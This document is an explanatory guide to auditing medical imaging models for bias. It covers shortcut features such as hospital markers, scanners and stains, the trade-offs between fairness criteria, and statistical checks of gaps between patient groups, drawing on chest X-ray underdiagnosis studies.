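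A drop like this could have other causes, such as milder disease in the second dataset. DeGrave and colleagues checked this by counting Valencia patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, and the drop remained. They also swapped the left and right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The model's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. For each image, at most four of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows that the marker can change the model's prediction.

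DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex at hospitals that had supplied no training data. If infection rates differ between men and women, a detector could therefore use sex as a shortcut and still do well at a new hospital. The study did not measure a gap between patient groups.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) examined COVID-19 datasets for shortcuts that any model might learn. Image sharpness and contrast could distinguish positive from negative cases in COVIDx, an early open collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. This analysis provides weaker evidence than a test that exchanges the markers, because it does not show whether a particular diagnostic model relies on the shortcut.

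### Scanners and hospital routines

The hip fracture study is unusual because it tested how much of its performance a model would keep without help from other variables. Badgeley and colleagues had 23,602 X-rays from 9,024 patients, and 3% of the images showed a fracture. From the image alone, their models predicted all 19 of the other variables better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. They also predicted whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority about as well as they detected a fracture (AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.78).

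The researchers then built smaller test sets in which each fracture image had one counterpart without a fracture. They chose the counterparts in four ways:

| How they chose the image without a fracture | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all five patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Matching does not make fractures harder to see, so a model that had learned what fractures look like should have detected them in every version of the test. This model did no better than guessing when the patients without fractures were matched to the fracture patients on every recorded variable (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). An audit that matched only on age and sex, as one focused on demographics might, would have missed almost all of the problem.

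Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had built in Australia, and its AUROC stayed at 0.99. They had fewer variables to match on, but the models also differed. Gale's first located the hip joint and then analysed it at high resolution. The Mount Sinai model was given the whole X-ray shrunk to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised in ten numbers, and it was trained on only 572 fracture images. It probably relied on the scanner and the patient's circumstances because fractures were so hard to learn from that input.

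This kind of shortcut can mislead doctors even when the model's average accuracy is good. A doctor who knows that a patient is elderly and has just fallen will consider that alongside the model's score. If the score already reflects those facts, the doctor counts them twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's score with patient data as if the two were independent, which gave an AUROC of 0.84. A model trained on the images and patient data together reached 0.86. The researchers did not compare error rates between patient groups.

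Even two machines of the same model can differ enough to provide a shortcut. Bender and colleagues studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends pulses of laser light into tissue and records the resulting ultrasound. They aimed to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs, in calf scans of 295 people from two machines. After the team corrected the images for faulty sensors and other known defects, a network could still identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0, and with 0.98 from patches three millimetres square, about 1% of the image. Detecting the disease was much harder, with an AUROC of about 0.77.

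They then trained disease classifiers on data with different degrees of association between the machine and the disease, measured by the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables that runs from −1 to 1. With no association, sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) did not differ significantly between the machines. At a coefficient of 0.5, the classifier tended to label people ill if one machine had scanned them and healthy if the other had. With a perfect association, it based its labels entirely on the machine.

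Bias was already evident at a strength of 0.25, which is a modest imbalance. If half of the people are ill and each machine scans half of everyone, one machine scans 62.5% of the ill people and 37.5% of the healthy ones, an odds ratio of 2.8. In Zech and colleagues' data, the odds ratio between hospital and pneumonia was 43. There is no general threshold for when bias appears, though. Bender and colleagues note that weaker associations are more dangerous when the machine is easy to recognise and the disease is hard to see, as they were here. The two machines were also different versions of the same scanner model, so identical ones might be harder to tell apart.

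Bender and colleagues measured gaps between machines, not between patient groups. Their published breakdown of patients by machine and sex suggests that a shortcut based on the machine would have little effect on the difference between the sexes in this dataset. One machine scanned 87 men and 61 women, and the other scanned 77 men and 67 women, which gives an odds ratio of 1.24 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 2.0.

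The same team had already measured a gap between patient groups when sex itself was the shortcut, using photoacoustic scans of 147 people (Knopp, Bender and colleagues, 2025, *Shortcut learning leads to sex bias in deep learning models*). A network could recognise sex from calf scans with an AUROC of 0.75, with a wide confidence interval (0.52 to 0.94). The researchers then trained disease classifiers on sets with equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers of ill and healthy people, but varied the share of men among the ill. When every ill person in the training set was a man, the classifier's AUROC was 0.21 lower on a balanced test set than on a test set with the same imbalance as the training set.

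The difference in missed diagnoses between the sexes also generally grew with the imbalance, though the average difference fell slightly at the most extreme imbalance. Knopp and colleagues compared the ratio of false negatives to false positives in women and men, not the share of ill patients that the model missed in each sex. The test pool contained only 40 people, but this is one of the few experiments that changed the shortcut in training and measured the effect on a patient group.

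For breast MRI, *SpurBreast* (2025) provides data for similar experiments. In one of its datasets the label is associated with the scanner's magnetic field strength, and in another with vertical alignment. A third contains neither association, so researchers can test whether models rely on these acquisition factors by comparing models with and without the shortcut. Linking that reliance to a gap between patient groups would also require information about which groups the patients belonged to.

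### Ink and stains

Doctors sometimes mark the skin around a mole before removing it. Winkler and colleagues (2019) found that the ink made a model designed to distinguish harmless moles from melanomas rate several harmless moles as more suspicious, and its specificity fell significantly. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* discusses this effect in relation to its own photographs, some of which also contained surgical markings. The paper suggests that the ink was less of a problem there because the dataset had no harmless moles, but it notes a theoretical risk that doctors would mark the more suspicious-looking melanomas more often.

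The evidence on ink covers marked and unmarked moles but does not compare patient groups. An auditor could compare groups by recording skin tone alongside the ink. If doctors mark harmless moles more often in one group, that group would receive more false alarms. The melanoma photographs could not have supported this comparison because almost all showed patients with fair skin.

Tissue slides carry subtler traces of the hospital they came from, because laboratories preserve, stain and scan tissue in different ways. Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, found that networks could easily identify the hospital from slides of more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection to which many hospitals contributed. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998 across the six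 cancers they studied. Standard methods for evening out the colours lowered it only modestly, and it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer.

Howard and colleagues trained models in two ways to see how much other predictions depended on the hospital. First they divided the slides into three parts without regard to hospital, trained on two and tested on the third, so the same hospitals could appear in both training and testing. Then they repeated this but kept all of each hospital's slides in one part, using an optimisation method to make the mix of outcomes as similar as possible across the parts.

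The models could predict 56 tumour and patient characteristics under the first method, but could no longer detect 20 of them under the second. Features with a clear basis in the tissue, such as the grade of head and neck tumours, mostly remained predictable. The AUROC for predicting genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507 for breast cancer and from 0.789 to 0.504 for one type of lung cancer, both close to chance. The models had apparently inferred ancestry from the hospital, since hospitals serve different populations. For colorectal cancer the AUROC fell only from 0.883 to 0.795, so ancestry remained partly predictable even at unfamiliar hospitals.

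A model that infers ancestry from the hospital may misclassify individual patients. Among the hospitals that contributed breast cancer slides, only the University of Chicago had a majority of patients with African ancestry. Models trained on other Chicago slides were more likely to wrongly assign African ancestry to patients there than models trained without them. The finding is suggestive at best, because it rests on 20 patients, only three of whom had European ancestry.

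These were errors in predicting ancestry. Howard and colleagues did not compare diagnostic errors between ancestry groups, but their results make such a gap plausible. Predictions of whether a cancer would progress within three years also worsened for two cancers when the researchers kept hospitals apart. A model trained to predict outcomes could learn that slides with a certain stain come from a hospital whose patients fare badly, and then predict poor outcomes for everyone treated there. Keeping hospitals apart isn't a perfect test, because it can also remove a real biological association found at only one hospital.

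Pathology networks that developers train once and reuse for other tasks can also encode which institution a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) tried to identify the institution from two networks' embeddings of 8,579 slides from the same atlas, which came from more than 140 institutions. Accuracy was 70% with a network trained on everyday objects and over 86% with KimiaNet, which has the same structure but learned to classify cancer types on slides from the atlas. These results do not establish that KimiaNet uses the institution to classify cancers, and they do not measure error rates in patient groups.

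### Predictions that should be impossible

A model's ability to predict something its input could not show is a useful warning. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?*, an essay on the language people use about AI, describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans. The network was moderately accurate, which the essay presents as an example of the chance patterns that networks can find in large datasets, even in random numbers.

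Another explanation, more important for an audit, is that the X-rays contain something associated with diet. This must be true if the model remains accurate on new patients, because chance patterns should disappear in that test. The hospital and the patient's ethnic background are obvious candidates. An auditor can apply the same idea by training a network to predict a few things that should not be visible in the image. If it succeeds, the list of candidate features is incomplete. The network that recognised priority orders from hip X-rays is a more ordinary example.

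Hill and colleagues' network also came with heat maps of the image regions behind its predictions, so having such a map is no evidence that a prediction makes medical sense. The bean experiment demonstrated a shortcut but did not measure a gap between patient groups.

### Shortcuts and group gaps in the documented cases

| Feature | Task | Evidence of the shortcut | Evidence of a gap between patient groups |
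|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Pneumonia on chest X-rays | Larger prevalence differences raised AUROC at known hospitals and lowered it elsewhere (Zech and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Image source and markers | COVID-19 on chest X-rays | Exchanging markers changed the predictions (DeGrave and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Scanner, hospital routine and patient variables | Hip fracture on X-rays | AUROC fell to 0.52 after matching (Badgeley and colleagues) | Not measured |
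| Individual machine | Artery disease on photoacoustic scans | Bias grew with the link between machine and disease (Bender and colleagues) | Measured between machines only |
| Patient's sex | Artery disease on photoacoustic scans | AUROC was 0.21 lower on balanced data (Knopp and colleagues) | Measured between women and men, in 40 test patients |
| Field strength or vertical alignment | Breast MRI classification | Association built into the data (*SpurBreast*) | Not measured |
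| Surgical ink | Melanoma on skin images | Specificity fell for marked moles (Winkler and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Staining and other traces of the hospital | Tumour and patient characteristics on tissue slides | 20 of 56 characteristics became undetectable at unfamiliar hospitals (Howard and colleagues) | Errors in predicted ancestry at one hospital, no diagnostic gap measured |
| Unidentified | Diet from knee X-rays | Moderate accuracy on an implausible task (Hill and colleagues) | Not measured |

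## Choose a fairness criterion

After listing suspect features, an auditor decides which differences between patient groups would count as unfair. A fairness criterion consists of a measure and a rule for how it should compare across groups. In *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025) found 62 fairness metrics in 41 studies. Fewer than a third of the metrics were designed for health care. Many are versions of a few basic criteria, and a model usually cannot satisfy all of those criteria at once.

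### Six criteria

In the definitions below, Y is 1 if a patient has the disease and 0 if not, Ŷ is 1 if the model classifies the patient as positive, R is the model's score and A is the patient's group.

| Criterion | Definition | Meaning for a patient |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ A = a) is equal for all groups a | The chance of a positive result is the same in every group |
| Equal opportunity | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = 1, A = a) is equal for all groups a | The model is equally likely to detect an ill patient from any group |
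| Equalized odds | P(Ŷ = 1 ∣ Y = y, A = a) is equal for all groups a, both for y = 1 and for y = 0 | In addition, healthy patients from every group have the same chance of a false alarm |
| Predictive parity | P(Y = 1 ∣ Ŷ = 1, A = a) is equal for all groups a | A positive result means the same risk of disease in every group |
| Calibration by groups | P(Y = 1 ∣ R = r, A = a) = r for every score r and group a | A score of 30% means a 30% risk in every group |
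| Worst-group performance | The lowest value of a chosen measure, such as sensitivity, in any group a is above a set minimum | No patient belongs to a group that the model serves worse than the minimum |

Equal opportunity means equal sensitivity across groups, and equalized odds also requires an equal false positive rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed both as alternatives to demographic parity, which requires a model to select the same share of each group. They criticised demographic parity on two grounds. A model could satisfy it by selecting ill patients in one group and healthy patients in another. And if prevalence differs between the groups, even a model that made no mistakes would violate it.

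Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, to be equal across groups. It resembles calibration by groups, but Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score can violate it, for example if the positive scores in one group lie further above the threshold than those in another.

### Why the criteria conflict

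For example, groups A and B might each have 1,000 patients, with a prevalence of 20% in A and 10% in B. The model has a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 200 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 160 | 80 |
| False positives | 80 | 90 |
| Share of patients with a positive result | 24% | 17% |
| PPV | 67% | 47% |
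| Ill patients among those with a negative result | 40 of 760 (5.3%) | 20 of 830 (2.4%) |

Equalized odds holds, but demographic parity and predictive parity do not. Changing the model to satisfy either of them would break equalized odds. For predictive parity, this follows from an equation that Chouldechova derived, in which p is the prevalence:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

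To raise the PPV in group B to 67% while keeping its sensitivity at 80%, the model would need a false positive rate of 4.4% in that group, compared with 10% in group A. Keeping the false positive rate at 10% instead would require a sensitivity of 180%, which is impossible. If two groups have different prevalences but the same PPV, their false positive rates or false negative rates must differ, except in degenerate cases such as a model with no false positives.

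Demographic parity has a similar drawback. To match group A's 24% positive rate, the model would have to give 240 positive results in group B, where only 100 patients are ill. At least 140 would be false alarms, a false positive rate of at least 15.6%. *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) cites a general bound: under demographic parity, the two groups' misclassification rates add up to at least the difference in prevalence, which is 10 percentage points here.

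Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had found that it had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white defendants, and its developer replied that it satisfied predictive parity. Both claims were correct. Because the recorded reoffending rates differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, a score with predictive parity had to have unequal error rates.

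Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores instead of yes-or-no classifications. They considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, ill patients have the same average score in both groups, and healthy patients have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have the same prevalence or the model predicts perfectly.

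The reason is that the average score in a calibrated group equals its prevalence. If ill patients have an average score of z and healthy patients an average of x in both groups, then in each group

p × z + (1 − p) × x = p

Both sides are linear in p, so if they are equal at two different prevalences, they are equal at every prevalence. Setting p to 0 gives x = 0, and setting it to 1 gives z = 1, so every healthy patient must score 0 and every ill patient 1. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that satisfying the conditions approximately requires nearly equal prevalences or nearly perfect prediction, so allowing a very small tolerance does not remove the conflict.

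Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) showed in *On Fairness and Calibration* that calibration can often coexist with one of the other two conditions. But if nobody can improve the model for the worse-served group, no method does better than withholding information about patients in the other group. Suppose the scores are calibrated and ill patients average 0.6 in group A and 0.5 in group B. To close this gap, the hospital would have to replace the scores of a random quarter of group A's patients with the group's prevalence, 0.2. This would widen the gap in average scores between the two groups' healthy patients from 0.04 to 0.07. Closing a gap by making the better-served group worse off is called levelling down. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to it, especially in health care.

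These results still allow a calibrated score to produce equal error rates at one particular threshold, as Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) showed in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*. In every group, the PPV must be at least as high as the threshold, and the share of ill patients among negative results must be below it. The worked example meets these conditions if the model gives scores of 67% or 5.3% in group A and 47% or 2.4% in group B. These scores are calibrated, and any threshold between 5.3% and 47% gives a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 10% in both groups. However, the PPVs still differ, and a score with only two values per group gives doctors less information than a finer one could.

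### Match the criterion to the clinical use

In screening and triage, the main harm is usually missed disease, so equal opportunity is a sensible first choice. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) argues that wrongly calling a patient healthy can be worse than giving the wrong diagnosis, because a misdiagnosed patient still receives care and the clinician may notice the mistake.

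Their results also show that the choice of criterion can change which group appears to be at a disadvantage. In most of their datasets, the models were more likely to call an ill patient healthy if the patient was female or younger. But among patients whom the models called healthy, women and younger people were generally less likely to be ill. An audit based on this second measure would have suggested that men and older people were at a disadvantage. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences in prevalence. The two measures also disagree in the worked example, where the model misses 20% of ill patients in both groups but a negative result is less reliable in group A.

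If a positive result leads to an invasive procedure such as a biopsy, false alarms matter more. A healthy person deciding whether to attend screening would want to know the false positive rate, which is 10% in both groups of the example. Someone deciding whether to have a biopsy after a positive result would want to know the PPV. In group B, 90 of the 170 biopsies would be unnecessary, compared with 80 of 240 in group A. A hospital could keep the error rates equal and still tell doctors the PPV for each group.

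Calibration within each group matters most when doctors read a model's score as a risk. If a score of 30% meant a 40% risk in one group and a 20% risk in another, doctors would have a reason to treat patients with the same score differently. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) focuses mainly on calibration for this kind of model.

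Calibration alone is not enough, however, as Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*. A model that gives every patient their group's prevalence as their risk score is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell ill patients from healthy ones within a group. Petersen and colleagues therefore also want the model to separate ill from healthy patients about equally well in each group, for instance with similar AUROCs. A model can be calibrated in each group and have equal AUROCs even when prevalence differs between groups. But depending on the cut-off, such a model can still give one group a far larger or smaller share of scarce treatment places than its share of the ill patients.

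Matos and colleagues generally prefer measures that do not depend on a threshold, because developers often choose thresholds arbitrarily. That makes sense during development, but once a hospital has fixed a threshold, an audit should measure the errors at that threshold, because those are the errors patients are exposed to. They also advise against reporting equalized odds as a single number, because it mixes missed disease with false alarms. Reporting the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate side by side is clearer.

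Demographic parity is rarely a good target for a diagnostic model, but an auditor can measure it without disease labels, which helps if the labels reflect unequal care. One widely used American model predicted health costs as a stand-in for health needs and underestimated the needs of Black patients. Comparing its predictions with actual costs would not have exposed the problem.

Matos and colleagues suggest aiming for a minimum acceptable performance in every group instead of equality regardless of the consequences. They note that AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.80 may have very different clinical implications from 0.70 and 0.60, although the gap is the same. A hospital cannot meet a minimum by worsening performance for the groups that do better. However, groups can still differ widely above the minimum, and if an audit covers many small groups, the lowest result may be low by chance.

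### Which criteria can reveal a shortcut

Sensitivity and the false positive rate differ between groups when a shortcut is unevenly spread across them, as with chest drains in men and women. These measures are also fairly stable. Parikh and colleagues show that if only the prevalence in each group changes, while ill and healthy patients otherwise look the same to the model, equalized odds still holds but demographic parity may not.

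But unequal error rates do not prove that a model uses a shortcut. If a disease really is more common in older people, a sound model with a single threshold could have higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate in that group. Failing demographic parity is even weaker evidence of a shortcut, since a perfect model would give positive results to 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

Calibration within each group can be falsely reassuring. Suppose 20% of patients in group A and 10% in group B have the disease. A model that detects only a patient's group, and gives everyone their group's disease rate as a score, would be perfectly calibrated within each group. But with a threshold of 15%, it would call everyone in group A positive and miss every ill patient in group B.

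The same can happen with a device. The model described earlier ignores the lungs and gives a score of 0.75 to images with a drain and 0.25 to the rest. These scores match the share of patients in each group who have a pneumothorax in the training data, so the model is calibrated for both groups there. But with a threshold of 0.5, it misses every patient who has a pneumothorax but no drain.

Ordinary training favours this kind of calibration, as Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. For a model trained to minimize squared error, they derived the bound

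calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(L − L*)

The calibration gap is the average difference between a patient's score and the actual risk among patients with the same score and group. L is the model's expected loss on the population, and L* is the loss of the best possible score based on both the input and the patient's group. As L approaches L*, the calibration gap approaches zero, even if calibration is not a training goal. If L exceeds L* by 0.0001, the gap is at most 0.04.

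The guarantee is weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up a share s of the patients, the bound is 2 × √((L − L*) / s), which is 0.09 for a group of 5%. The bound applies even if the model does not receive the group as an input. But if the group helps to predict the disease and the input does not reveal the group, L may stay well above L*, making the bound too loose to be useful. Chest X-rays reveal sex and, to a large extent, race, so a model trained on them can often adjust its scores to each group.

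This result doesn't protect against shortcuts, because a shortcut also lowers the loss on data like the training data. A calibration check on data with the original prevalences could therefore fail to reveal that a model relies on drains. Kina and Petersen instead propose calibrating predictions for patients with and without drains to the same prevalence.

None of the six criteria can show why a gap exists, because situations with different causes can produce identical statistics for labels, predictions and groups, as Hardt and colleagues proved.

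### Whether a metric can capture harm

Matos and colleagues object that most fairness metrics do not show how a model affects patients' health. Equal sensitivity, for example, treats a missed early cancer in the same way as a missed cancer that is already beyond treatment. Among their 62 metrics, they found only one that measured clinical usefulness, the subgroup net benefit:

net benefit = sensitivity × p − false positive rate × (1 − p) × w

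The weight w is the harm of one false alarm relative to the benefit of detecting one ill patient. It equals t / (1 − t), where t is the risk of disease at which follow-up becomes worthwhile.

If follow-up is worthwhile at a risk of 10% or more, w is 1/9. The model in the worked example then has a net benefit, counted in detected cases, of 151 per 1,000 patients in group A and 70 in group B. If follow-up is so dangerous that it is worthwhile only at a risk of 50% or more, w is 1 and the net benefit falls to 80 in group A and −10 in group B. The model would then do more harm than good in group B, even though it satisfies equalized odds.

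Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2025) tested subgroup net benefit on models for diabetes prevention and lung cancer screening, and recommend that developers report it routinely (*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*). However, a group with a lower prevalence will tend to have a lower net benefit even if the model works equally well there, and someone still has to decide how many false alarms one detected case is worth.

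An imperfect metric is still useful if the auditor states it in advance, along with the groups, the threshold and the largest acceptable gap. Other people can then check the result or argue that the auditor chose the wrong measure. Without such a commitment, a developer can often point to a criterion that the model satisfies while critics point to one that it violates, as happened with COMPAS. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, measures several criteria and leaves the hospital to decide which violations are unacceptable, which it should do before it sees the results.

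## Measure the gap and rule out other explanations

Once an auditor has chosen a criterion, the patient groups and a threshold, calculating the gap requires only the model's scores, the labels and each patient's recorded attributes. Explaining the gap is harder, because the groups may differ in age, diseases, hospitals or label accuracy, and a small group may have a poor result by chance. These possibilities all affect how to interpret a 2021 study of chest X-ray models that shaped later research.

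### The underdiagnosis study

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained the same kind of network on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection, and all three combined (707,626 images). They measured the underdiagnosis rate as the false positive rate for the label "no finding", which applied to every image without a positive disease label. A "false positive" in their paper therefore means a missed illness, not a false alarm.

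The team's earlier paper, *CheXclusion* (2020), compared sensitivity for individual diseases. Women and patients under 20 consistently had worse results, but no single disease had the largest gap for every attribute and dataset. The "no finding" label gave the team one measure with an obvious clinical meaning.

In MIMIC-CXR, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black patients, Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or insured by Medicaid. The researchers had race and insurance data only for MIMIC-CXR, and about 100,000 of its images lacked them because the hospital had collected these details only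 from patients admitted to intensive care.

Women and younger patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and in the combined data. *Medical Imaging Algorithms Exacerbate Biases in Underdiagnosis*, an earlier version of the paper, described the CheXpert difference between the sexes as slight in its supplement. The pattern reversed in the NIH data, where men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the figure for patients over 80 is based on only 37 images. The NIH hospital is also unusual because it admits patients because they have an illness that its institutes are studying. Its collection shares only some disease labels with the others, so "no finding" there means the absence of a different set of diseases.

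Groups with a higher underdiagnosis rate generally had a lower overdiagnosis rate, meaning that the models called a smaller share of healthy patients in those groups ill. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that this could not be noise, because a model that was simply less accurate for a group would make more errors of both kinds. This is a good argument against noise, but the same pattern appears whenever a model gives one group higher "no finding" scores overall, whatever the reason.

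### Could the gap be due to chance?

If n patients with the disease are a random sample and the model detects a share p of them, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

A sensitivity of 80% measured on 50 ill patients has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. On 800 ill patients, the margin is about 3 points. Sensitivity is measured only on ill patients, so if prevalence is 10%, an auditor needs about 500 patients from a group to find 50 who are ill. A gap of 10 points between a group with 50 ill patients and one with 800 could easily be due to chance.

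The formula works poorly for small groups and for rates close to 0% or 100%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a free toolbox for this kind of audit, uses the Wilson interval instead. If a model detects 40 of 50 cases, the Wilson interval runs from 67% to 89%.

The confidence intervals in the underdiagnosis study reflect how much the results varied between training runs, not how much they would vary with different patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained each model five times with different random starting points and tested all five versions on the same patients. They left out groups with 15 or fewer members, but even with 16 ill patients, a sensitivity of 80% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

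Repeated images make the problem worse. Suppose a group has 50 ill patients with four almost identical X-rays each. Treating the 200 images as independent gives a margin of 5.5 points, although the real one is still close to 11. The usual solution is to resample patients instead of images:

1. Draw as many patients as the test set contains, with replacement, and include all the images of each patient drawn.
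2. Recalculate the gap.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times and take the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

Lotfinia and colleagues measured how much it matters whether a test resamples patients or counts images as independent. They shuffled the recorded race among patients, so that any difference between the groups was due to chance. A sound test should then give a p-value below 0.05 about 5% of the time. For false positive rates, this happened in 5.2% of tests when they resampled patients and in 52% when they counted images as independent. The corresponding figures were 6.5% and 20.7% for sensitivity, and 6.2% and 13.3% for AUROC. Keeping only one image per patient also avoids the problem, but discards data.

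Chance alone almost always produces some difference between the best and worst groups. With four groups of 50 ill patients and a true sensitivity of 80% in each, the best and worst results will differ by about 12 percentage points on average. An auditor should compare the observed difference with the one expected by chance rather than with zero.

Testing more groups produces more false findings. Two sexes, four race groups, four age bands and three types of insurance make 96 combinations. If the model worked equally well for all of them, about five would still look significant at the 5% level. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false finding would exceed 99%. The meval toolbox applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which keeps that chance at 5% or less. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the first to be below 0.05/96, the second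 below 0.05/95 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Lotfinia and colleagues used the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the significant results.

Sutariya and Petersen also reduce the number of tests by comparing each group only with patients who differ on every attribute that defines it, for example women under 25 with men aged 25 or over. They warn against picking groups to test after looking at the results. They add that some familiar measures are unsuitable for comparing groups, because the area under the precision-recall curve depends on prevalence and the usual calibration error depends on sample size.

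The gap in the underdiagnosis study was too large to be due to chance. Lotfinia and colleagues rechecked the 12.2-point difference between groups defined by race and sex in MIMIC-CXR. Chance would produce a difference of about 1.7 points if every image were independent, and about 3.6 points after adjusting for repeated images.

### Labels, prevalence and confounding

Several researchers accepted that the error rates differed but questioned the explanation. *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* (Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker, 2022) pointed out that the groups differed in size, age and how common each disease was, and possibly in how accurately doctors had diagnosed them. In CheXpert, for example, "no finding" applied to 7% of white, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15%, 14% and 21% of those under 40. A model trained on these data will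 tend to give younger women higher "no finding" scores. With one threshold for everyone, it will miss more of their illnesses, even if the relation between image and disease is the same at every age.

Wrong labels are harder to deal with, particularly because the test images came from the same source as the training images. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 patients in a group are ill, but doctors missed the illness in 100 of them. The labels list 400 patients as ill and 600 as healthy. A model that repeated the doctors' mistakes exactly would look perfect, although it missed 20% of the ill patients. A model that found all 500 would appear to raise 100 false alarms, so it would look worse in this group than in a group with correct labels.

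Bernhardt and colleagues therefore saw a contradiction in the study. Interpreting the gap as underdiagnosis requires correct test labels, but if those are correct, the training labels from the same source should be too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them. This argument seems too strict. If doctors' mistakes follow no visible pattern, a model cannot reproduce them case by case. It would instead learn that similar images are labeled "healthy" somewhat more often in one group, and give everyone in that group higher "no finding" scores. Some patients whom doctors had diagnosed correctly would then cross the threshold and rightly be counted as underdiagnosed by the model. Biased labels could therefore have produced the measured gap, but the data are not enough to establish that they did.

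There is direct evidence that the labels were unreliable. Bernhardt and colleagues cite an F1 score of only 0.76 for CheXpert's "no finding" label against radiologists' annotations. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases found. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) reports significant label bias for "no finding" in MIMIC-CXR and suggests that it may explain part of the gap between age groups. An auditor who suspects the labels should have experts relabel a sample of test images from every group.

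Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, objected that researchers must account for confounding factors before they attribute a difference to a patient group. Age can confound comparisons by insurance type, for example, because Medicare mainly covers older Americans. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare patients out of their insurance comparison for this reason. In the data that Lotfinia and colleagues used, 81% of images from Medicare patients were of people aged 60 or over, compared with 28% for Medicaid patients and 32% for privately insured patients.

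When Lotfinia's team compared insurance groups within each hospital, the AUROC differed significantly in 59 of 117 models and the false positive rate in 116. When they compared patients within the same age band as well, those counts fell to 0 and 18. Age seems to explain a good part of the insurance gap, but the drop in counts may overstate how much. The median difference in false positive rate fell only from 8.9 to 6.3 points, while the difference expected by chance rose from 2.0 to 5.4 points because the groups were smaller.

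In a published reply to their critics, Seyyed-Kalantari's team agreed with several points about differences in prevalence, training on biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label, according to The Pathologist, a trade magazine. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such models.

### Matching the groups

One way to test these objections is to make the groups more alike and measure the gap again. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) trained one DenseNet-121 on CheXpert and another on MIMIC-CXR. They set each threshold to give a 20% false positive rate across all patients. Then they resampled the test images to make the race groups equal in size and similar in age and disease prevalence.

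| Measure | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underdiagnosis rate, CheXpert | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 23% → 20% |
| Underdiagnosis rate, MIMIC-CXR | 19% → 20% | 17% → 19% | 25% → 21% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, CheXpert | 77% → 78% | 78% → 80% | 71% → 72% |
| Sensitivity for pleural effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 84% → 85% | 84% → 82% | 79% → 80% |

The arrows show the change from the original to the matched test set. The underdiagnosis gap disappeared in CheXpert and shrank from 8 to 2 points in MIMIC-CXR. The original CheXpert gap may have been due to chance, since Lotfinia and colleagues later calculated that chance alone would produce a difference of about 2 points between groups of this size. The larger MIMIC-CXR gap was statistically significant in their recheck.

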